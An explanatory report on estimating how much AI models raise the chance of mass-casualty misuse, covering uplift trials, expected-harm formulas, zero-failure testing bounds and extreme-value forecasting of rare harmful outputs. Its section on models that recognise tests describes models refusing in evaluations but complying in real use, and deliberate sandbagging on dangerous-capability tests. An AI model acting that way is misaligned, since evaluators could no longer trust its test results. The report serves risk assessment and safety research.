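# Estimating the Probability That AI Helps Someone Cause a Catastrophe

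## What has to be estimated

AI companies and governments increasingly try to judge how much a new AI model would help someone kill many people or do billions of dollars of damage, ideally before the public can use it. Most of these models are large language models, which write text, answer questions and carry out longer and longer tasks on a computer. Some laws and company safety policies tie their limits to such outcomes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises California's SB-53 as concerning risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. Events that large are rare, and some of the ones people worry about have never happened, so nobody can work out their probability by counting past cases.

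Suppose researchers run a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, and more of the AI group finish. That result is compatible with almost no change in the probability of a catastrophe and with a large one. The change depends on how many people try to cause a catastrophe, what other steps they would have to complete, how often they would have succeeded without AI, and how much harm a success would do, and a laboratory trial measures very little of this.

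### Three probabilities

Arguments about AI misuse involve three different probabilities, and people often quote one as if it were another.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work at the level of a single prompt. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The elicitation probability is the chance that one given prompt makes a model produce a specified behaviour when its answer is sampled. The direct way to estimate it is to send the prompt many times and count. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, below 1%, and that this holds even for some prompts that the model refuses on most tries. Small values add up. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$, the chance of at least one such output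 across $n$ prompts is

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

If the probability is one in a million per prompt, the probability of at least one occurrence in a million prompts is 63%. Widely used models receive billions of prompts a day.

The chance that a person who has the model completes a harmful task must be estimated separately, because the person has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work. Researchers estimate it by giving people safe stand-in tasks, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did with 153 laboratory novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. What a person can do with a model may differ a lot from what the model can do alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that language models working alone often scored higher on computer-based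 biology tasks than novices using them.

The last quantity to estimate is the chance that a catastrophe occurs in a given year. A limit on deaths or dollar losses applies to this chance.

The elicitation probability and the annual probability can be far apart, as an invented case shows. A model has an elicitation probability of one in a million for every prompt that asks for help with a certain weapon, and people send ten million such prompts a year. The expected number of harmful answers is then ten a year, and at least one is nearly certain (99.995%). Now suppose that one in 10,000 of these prompts comes from someone who would act on the answer, and that such a person, with the answer, succeeds one time in 100. The expected number of catastrophes is 10 × 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000 per year. If one prompt in 100 came from such a person, the expected number would be 100 times higher,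 at one in 1,000 per year, even though the elicitation probability is the same.

These figures assume that harmful answers are spread randomly across users, which can make the estimate too low. A determined person can write a script that sends one prompt a million times, which at these odds gives a 63% chance of getting the harmful answer. The estimate can also be too high, because the calculation counts every catastrophe that follows a harmful answer, including those the same person would have caused using information from a library.

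### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, or a proxy for it, when they add AI to the tools they already have. Measuring it corrects for what people could do without the AI. If $p_0$ is the chance without the AI and $p_1$ is the chance with it, absolute uplift is the difference $p_1 - p_0$, in percentage points, and relative uplift is the ratio $p_1 / p_0$.

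Absolute and relative uplift can give different impressions of the same result. In the cell-culture task that Hong and colleagues set, 68.8% of the participants with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those with only the internet. The absolute uplift was 13.5 percentage points and the relative uplift about 1.25. On the full core sequence of tasks, four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 points and the ratio 0.79, which makes a gap of one person look like a real handicap from using AI. Counting all participants, neither difference was statistically significant.

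The choice of measure matters most when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate, and so does a rise from 30% to 60%. Over 100 attempts, though, going from 1% to 2% adds one success on average, while going from 30% to 60% adds 30. If each success killed 1,000 people, that would be 1,000 additional deaths in one case and 30,000 in the other. (A doubling from 1% is not harmless for that reason. If a success could kill a million people, one more per 100 attempts would be very bad indeed.)

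Published results are often ratios. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a newsletter report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a dangerous virology procedure as novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group. A fivefold gain could be a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, depending on the comparison group's rate. Some ratios compare scores instead of success rates. Anterola and colleagues list trials by the AI company Anthropic in which experts with AI earned 1.82 and later 1.97 times as many points for a written protocol as those without it, but a protocol with twice the points does not necessarily work twice as often.

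Any uplift figure is also specific to the models that the participants used. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined conversations from the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made.

### From success rates to expected harm

To get from a success rate to harm in the world, risk analysts multiply three quantities:

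$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times P \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the average harm per success, in deaths or dollars. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for both cyberattacks and biological attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula but splits $N$ into the number of people or groups who try and the number of attempts each makes. The split is useful because AI can both draw in new attackers and let existing ones try more often.

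Uplift trials bear on $P$ alone. AI might change all three quantities, so the harm that it adds is the whole product with AI minus the whole product without it:

$$\text{added harm} = N_1 P_1 h_1 - N_0 P_0 h_0$$

The second term is the baseline risk, the risk that would exist without the AI system. Analysts have to decide what "without" means. Murray and colleagues use as their baseline a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical threats, according to the passage of its safety framework that Anterola and colleagues reproduce. If several equally capable models are already public, one more may add little to today's risk but a great deal relative to 2021.

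$P$ itself usually has parts. An attacker has to get through a series of steps, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. If $p_k$ is the chance of getting through step $k$ for someone who has got through all the earlier steps, then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

The probability of each step has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, because people who pass a hard first step are probably more skilled than average and so more likely to pass the second. An analyst who multiplies success rates from separate trials, each with a fresh group of novices, will tend to get too low a figure. Leaving out alternative routes also makes the estimate too low. If an attacker can try two independent routes through a step, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of passing the step is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, but a model that includes only one route would put it at 10%.

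### A worked example

An imaginary attack has four steps. Someone attempts it once every ten years on average, and a successful attempt kills 10,000 people. An AI model doubles the chance of getting through step 1 and changes nothing else.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 40% | 80% |
| Step 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Step 3 | 10% | 10% |
| Step 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 1% | 2% |
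| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a successful attack in a year | about 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 20 |

A trial of step 1 would show an absolute uplift of 40 percentage points, but the uplift for the whole attack is one percentage point, and the annual chance of a catastrophe rises by a tenth of a point. Relative uplift carries over to the whole attack. If the AI doubles the chance of success at one step and the other steps stay the same, it also doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The AI adds ten expected deaths per year, which is an average over many years with no deaths and a rare year with 10,000.

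Which step AI improves also limits how much it can raise the attack's chance of success. If a model made step 1 certain to succeed, the whole attack would still have only a 2.5% chance, because the other three steps together succeed one time in 40. Making step 3 certain would raise the chance to 10%. Large gains on an easy step can therefore matter less than modest-looking progress on the hardest one.

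The number of attempts can matter more than either. If the AI also encouraged more people to try, raising attempts from one to three every ten years, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 60 per year. That is an added harm of 50 deaths per year instead of 10, yet the result of the trial in step 1 would be the same.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A developer or regulator can set a limit at either end of this calculation. A limit stated as a probability or amount of harm is called a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing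 to fly and land safely should occur no more than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, and it serves as a proxy for risk. One example would be roughly "gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon." Koessler and colleagues consider capability an imperfect proxy because risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared.

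The worked example shows how loosely crossing a capability threshold can be connected to the risk a model adds. Suppose a company sets its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success at step 1. The AI in the example crosses it and adds ten expected deaths per year. If step 3 had a success rate of 0.1% instead of 10%, the AI would still cross the threshold but would add only 0.1 expected deaths per year. The release condition, or how a developer makes the model available, can also change the risk while the capability stays fixed. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on AI-enabled harm. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use over the internet, lower for vetted access, and potentially higher for open weights, where anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

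A large advantage of capability thresholds is that someone can test a model against them. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, but in 2024 they considered risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. That requires converting one into the other, which *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) attempts. According to Murray and colleagues, one question in this line of work is how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make certain pathogens by ten percentage points.

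### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even if everyone knew for certain that the attack in the worked example had a 0.2% chance of succeeding each year, or about 2% over ten years, they still could not say whether it would succeed in the next year or the next ten. This uncertainty is chance variation around a known rate, so more research would not reduce it.

In practice nobody knows the rate, but more evidence reduces that uncertainty. With only nine completions of the core sequence among 153 people, Hong and colleagues estimated that the ratio between the two groups' success rates was between 0.24 and 2.62, at 95% confidence. AI might have cut the novices' success rate by about three quarters, or more than doubled it.

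When a rate is uncertain, a "best guess" can also mean more than one number. An analyst might think it equally likely that the annual chance of some catastrophe is one in 100 or one in 100,000, and might well report the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, which is about one in 3,000. But given those beliefs, the probability that the catastrophe happens next year is the plain average, about one in 200, nearly all of which comes from the more pessimistic possibility. If the limit were one in 1,000, reporting the midpoint would make a risk that exceeds the limit appear to be within it.

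Risk models can mix up the two kinds of uncertainty, or include only one. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity, then draw many random values from those ranges to get a distribution for the total. The spread of that distribution reflects how unsure the experts are about average values. It leaves out how far the harm in a single year, or from a single attack, could differ from the average. Murray and colleagues warn that their method therefore probably understates total risk where a few extreme events cause much of the harm.

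Estimates of these quantities draw on statistical theory about tests that find no failures, extrapolation from small tests to large numbers of prompts, controlled trials, records of past attacks and observed misuse, expert forecasts, and risk models that combine several of these.

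## What testing without failures can show

Suppose a developer sends an AI model 10,000 requests for help with a weapon, and the model refuses every one. The true rate of harmful answers might be zero, but it might also be one in 20,000, because a model with that rate would give no harmful answers to 10,000 requests 61% of the time. Testing without failures can make high failure rates implausible, and more tests make lower rates implausible too, but it cannot show that failures never happen.

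### The rule of three

Suppose that every test has the same chance $p$ of ending in a failure, and that the tests are independent, so that one result does not change the odds for the next. The chance that $n$ tests in a row are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

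The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is approximately $-p$, so the equation becomes $np = 2.996$. Rounding 2.996 to 3 gives the rule of three. Medical researchers were recommending such bounds in the 1990s for complications that no patient had yet suffered, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

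| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The approximation is very close to the exact formula, which *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses as a stopping rule. For a bound of one in a million, the exact formula requires 2,995,731 tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. A rate of one in a million is not low for a widely used model.

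The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. (The same arithmetic works for years without an attack, although there are far fewer years than prompts.)

Small samples can hide even failures that an experimenter has arranged. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how language models respond when a tool breaks down at random, at rates set in advance. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 batches of 50 trials contained a breakdown. At a true rate of one in 1,000, about 95% of batches that size should contain none, so the zeros came from the small size of the batches.

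### The Bayesian version

Bayesian statistics gives the probability of future failures directly, but it needs a prior, which is a distribution describing how likely each value of $p$ seemed before the tests. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the chance that the next $m$ are clean as well is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

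If $m$ equals $n$, this probability is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, just over one half, so a model that has passed a million tests has about an even chance of passing another million. After three million clean tests, the chance of a billion uses without a failure is 0.3%, and the expected number of failures is about 333.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same result for hours of operation. A system that has run for some period without failure has a 50% chance of running for another period of that length without failure. They admitted that the prior behind this result, which treats all failure rates alike, is unrealistic. Most people who test a carefully built system expect it to work. Most of the paper discusses how much that expectation should count and what could justify it.

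### Routes to higher confidence

The aviation standard allows each critical system at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating compliance would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one test system. The guidance for certifying airliner software set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods could not give enough confidence, and relied on good practice instead.

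Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to similar conclusions at NASA. They took a somewhat stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a system that just met it would run before its first failure. One copy would take 1.1 million years on average, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years. But if a system handles only one input a day in use, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes only 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this case than to a flight control system, because a developer can run many copies at once and get through three million prompts fairly quickly.

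Testing also lets developers find and repair faults. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program is. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 time units, and testing had already taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, leaving faults that are harder to find and whose removal improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends in six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet the requirement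 would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Engineers protect hardware against breakdowns by installing spares, and some have tried this with software. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system running once a second would then have a chance of failure of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing for independence is also very hard, because joint failures have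 to be at least as rare as the failures allowed for the whole system.

A developer who relies on a model's refusals plus a separate filter has the same problem. A disguised request that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past the filter, so multiplying the two failure rates could make the combination look safer than it is.

A development method's good track record gives limited assurance about a new product. If nobody knows in advance how often the method works, ten successes in ten projects give a chance of only $(10+1)/(10+2)$, or 92%, that the eleventh product meets its requirement. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini had no way to measure that resemblance. Mathematical proofs can rule out certain faults, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

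Combining these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, though Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest. In their example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. A test without failures can persuade an assessor that the system meets this requirement only if the assessor already gave it at least a 46% chance of running that long before seeing the result. Under other priors, the figure is closer to 50%. Almost all of the confidence comes from the prior, so the prior needs strong evidence of its own.

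An airliner's software may well meet the standard, but they thought nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on such high reliability. British nuclear guidelines already did this in a way, because they barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

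In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their original paper after two decades and thought its message still held. Some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the more tests one runs, the more the remaining doubt concerns the test set-up and the program that judges the answers. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They said that if they had to rewrite the original paper, they would put more weight on how confident one can be in a claim.

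### What prior evidence can add

One reply to the 1993 papers is to claim that a program has no relevant faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, explain why this can be more useful than evidence of a low failure rate. A program without such faults never fails, however long people use it. Its chance of running without failure for any number of uses is therefore at least the probability that it has no such faults, called the probability of perfection. The paper's example is a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. A system that fails once in ten million flights has only a 70% chance of completing them all without a failure, but a 90% probability of perfection would guarantee at least a 90% chance. That guarantee would also hold for three billion car trips, where a failure rate of one in a billion leaves only a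 5% chance of no failures.

Evidence for the 90% is hard to find. Bertolino and Strigini considered such claims plausible for extremely simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for narrow classes of failure that a formal proof rules out. They wanted statistics on how often similar programs had turned out to be free of defects, or how often similar proofs had missed something, but hardly anyone was collecting them. They also wanted realistic testing to continue, because a program that isn't perfect can be very unreliable. For example, the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission.

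A probability of perfection is also useful for assessing a backup. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, describes a result by Littlewood and Rushby for a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. The chance that the system fails on a demand is at most the failure rate of the main channel times the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the main channel fails on one in 10,000 demands and the backup has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system's chance of failure is at most one in a million per demand. Multiplying is valid because a perfect backup works even on the inputs that make the main channel fail, whereas two ordinary channels may fail on the same inputs.

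Another reply, called conservative Bayesian inference, starts from the fact that few assessors can defend a complete prior. They state only the parts for which they have evidence, and then calculate the worst result that any prior with those parts could give. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out a general solution. In the simplest case the assessor states only a probability of perfection, $P$. If $s$ is the chance that an imperfect version would pass $n$ tests, then after $n$ clean tests the chance that the next $n$ are clean is

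$$\frac{P + (1-P)s^2}{P + (1-P)s}$$

The assessor does not know $s$, so the cautious choice is the value that makes this fraction smallest. With $P$ at 50%, the worst case is 83%. With $P$ at 10%, it is 48%, slightly below the even chance that a uniform prior gave.

Assuming less about the failure rate before testing can greatly increase the number of clean tests needed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will be clean. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst about everything else. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 clean tests, depending on the ranges chosen. Under some partial priors, no number of clean tests can reach the target once a failure has occurred.

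Language models look like poor candidates for a probability of perfection, because they are complex programs and no proof covers everything that people might ask them. The rare unwanted answers that Jones and colleagues found are also evidence against perfection. A developer might have better grounds for claiming that a model lacks the knowledge a task requires, so no prompt could bring it out. That claim would also need prior evidence, for example about what the training data contained.

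### Where language models break the assumptions

The prompts in a large test set are seldom all independent tests. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 prompts and uses a program to produce 1,000 rewordings of each, for three million in total. If the model treats all rewordings of a prompt alike, there are only 3,000 independent tests, and the bound on the failure probability is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Conservative Bayesian methods can allow for correlated tests, but more testing may then stop helping. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, under some prior beliefs, further tests without failures eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence in a system, because a system that is not quite good enough could also pass them.

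For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the meaning of a clean record also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test of two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a four-stage task. Each model had ten tries at every stage, from a prepared starting point, and failed all 40. The paper calculated how many attempts such a model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Counting each try at a stage as one attempt, the limit is 185 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but ten if the model keeps its progress.

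Both answers assume that the model's chance of passing a stage in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever happened in earlier stages. A hidden common cause, which the test does not check for, would break this assumption. Suppose one in ten copies of an agent has a set-up in which every step works, and the other nine always fail. The chance of passing two stages in a row is then one in ten, but multiplying the two success rates would give one in 100.

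Malicious users are a bigger problem for the rule of three, because they search for inputs that cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it from one environment to another. A single user of a language model can change the environment on purpose. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) names jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, as one way rare failures can become much more common in use.

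Suppose a certain phrase always gets a harmful answer, and one test prompt in a million contains it. The failure rate in testing will be about one in a million. If someone then posts the phrase online and one prompt in 1,000 contains it, the failure rate will rise to one in 1,000, even though the model has not changed. Finding no failures in a test of ordinary prompts therefore provides little evidence about what determined attackers could do, and forecasts that go beyond the tested sample depend on further assumptions about which prompts people will try.

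With millions of answers to grade, another model will usually have to decide which ones count as failures. If this grader catches a fraction $d$ of the failures, the upper bound becomes $3/(nd)$. For example, if it misses half of them, three million tests with no detected failures give a bound of one in 500,000. This correction works only if the grader misses failures at random. If it cannot recognise some kind of harmful answer, perhaps because the chemistry is too advanced for it, the test sets no limit on the rate of such answers, no matter how many prompts the developer sends. False alarms are a smaller problem, but they take time to check. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will flag about 300 in a run of three million, and people have to review them all before reporting that there were no failures.

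A clean record also applies only to the version of the model and the safeguards that were tested. Developers keep retraining and patching their models, and a patch for one jailbreak could make another possible. Salako and Muhammad cite a finding by Littlewood and Wright that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count, as if the repair had changed nothing, than to start counting again. Under the uniform prior, keeping the failure raises the number of tests needed for a 99% chance of 46 clean uses from 4,602 to 9,229. Even this isn't cautious enough if the repair made the model worse.

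### Models that recognise tests

If a language model can distinguish tests from real use, it might refuse harmful requests in tests but comply with them in real use. It might also underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Either behavior would make the model look safer than it is. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since it may behave badly in a scenario it classifies as a simulation, where its actions would have no real consequences.

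Many AI models can now recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gathered 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models whether each came from a test. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models in the study from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The real conversations came from public collections, so a model might do better or worse on a company's own traffic.

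Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, which shows what the models can recognise when prompted. Without a prompt, a model might not consider the possibility, and might not act on its suspicion if it did. Some models do raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

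Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more mixed, as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted in tests as it did with real users. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but they had trained the model to do it. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. Nayan and colleagues, also in 2026, found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a high score on one does not imply a high score on the others. Still, at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers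 intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

It seems reasonable to assume that current models can recognise many tests, and to treat the effect on any particular result as unknown until someone measures it. The effect could be large. If a model recognises 80% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, only the other 20% show how it acts when it believes the user is real. Three million clean tests would then give an upper bound of one in 200,000 on its failure rate in real use, instead of one in a million. If the model recognised every test, the tests would give no bound on that rate.

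## Predicting rare model outputs from smaller tests

Counting harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts reveals little about failure rates far below one in 1,000. The count also doesn't distinguish between refusals, though one refused prompt may have had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and another a one in a trillion chance. A developer who measures these chances can see how the highest one grows as more prompts are tested, then extend that trend to the number of prompts expected after release. If the trend continues, this can give estimates of failure rates too low to test directly.

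### The largest of many draws

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Its main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. The theorem applies to independent draws from the same distribution. If the distribution of their maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a limit as the number of draws grows, that limit must belong to one of three families, whatever the original distribution.

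The tail of the original distribution determines the family. In the Gumbel family, extreme values become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. For example, in an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, one draw in 1,000 exceeds 6.9 and one in a million exceeds 13.8, so each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds 2.3 to the typical maximum. Fréchet tails are heavier, and each tenfold increase multiplies the typical maximum instead of adding to it. Death tolls from attacks may have a Fréchet tail. Reverse-Weibull tails have an upper limit, so the maximum eventually almost stops growing.

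The Gumbel case is convenient for forecasting. If $S(x)$ is the share of draws above $x$, then for large $x$

$$\log S(x) \approx ax + b$$

where $a$ is negative and the logarithm is natural. On a plot of $\log S(x)$ against $x$, the tail is close to a straight line. A forecaster can fit that line to the highest values in a small sample and extend it to values that would appear only in a much larger one.

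The theorem describes a limit that some distributions approach very slowly, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular sample is large enough to extrapolate from. Normal and lognormal distributions belong to the Gumbel family, but their tails still curve at realistic sample sizes, so a straight line fitted to 1,000 draws can be far off at a billion. The theorem also requires future draws to come from the same distribution as past ones, which is a strong assumption about people's prompts.

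### From test prompts to a forecast

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned this into a forecasting method for language models. They first estimated the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each prompt in a test set. Sampling answers is slow when harmful ones are rare, so in most experiments they chose one specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, even if it is as low as $10^{-30}$.

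They then convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$$

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, and one half becomes 0.37. The conversion spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so a forecast converted back to a probability can never exceed 100%.

Next, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to $\log S(\psi)$ by least squares. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as a score that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches, the second highest as one that about two in 1,000 reach, and so on. The score that one prompt in $n$ reaches is then

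$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

and the corresponding elicitation probability is

$$Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The original paper has a sign error in the first of these formulas.) Together, the formulas imply that $-\log Q_p(n)$ falls as a power of $n$.

The theorem alone does not show that the scores should have a Gumbel tail, so Jones and colleagues argue by analogy. A language model's average error falls roughly as a power law in the amount of computation used to train it. Searching through more prompts for the highest elicitation probability is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that the method works has to come from the accuracy of its forecasts.

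### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the example fits the line to two points instead of ten. The scores are −2.91 and −2.22, which gives $a = -3.32$ and $b = -14.28$. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the exponent of the probability.

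| Number of prompts | Score that one prompt in that number reaches | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |
| 1 million | −0.14 | about 1 in 3 (forecast) |

If the developer had instead sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the test would almost certainly have found no harmful answers. The forecast suggests that a set of 100,000 prompts would typically include a prompt that gets a harmful answer in about 10% of samples.

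Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, all of which follow from this line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts, here 10% for 100,000 prompts. This is a typical value, and the highest of $n$ prompts would exceed it 63% of the time even if the line were exactly right. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, here one in 100,000 for a threshold of 10%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of the $n$ prompts once. Here it is about 44% for 100,000 prompts, much higher than the 10% for the worst prompt, because many slightly less effective prompts also contribute.

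The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the elicitation probability of the one-in-1,000 prompt had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would have been 1.1% instead of 10%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues generated prompts with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and discarded any that contained the key term of the answer. They ran the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then compared them with results on larger sets of up to 90,000 prompts for the worst query and 500,000 for the aggregate risk. The longest forecasts were for sets about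 three orders of magnitude larger than the test set.

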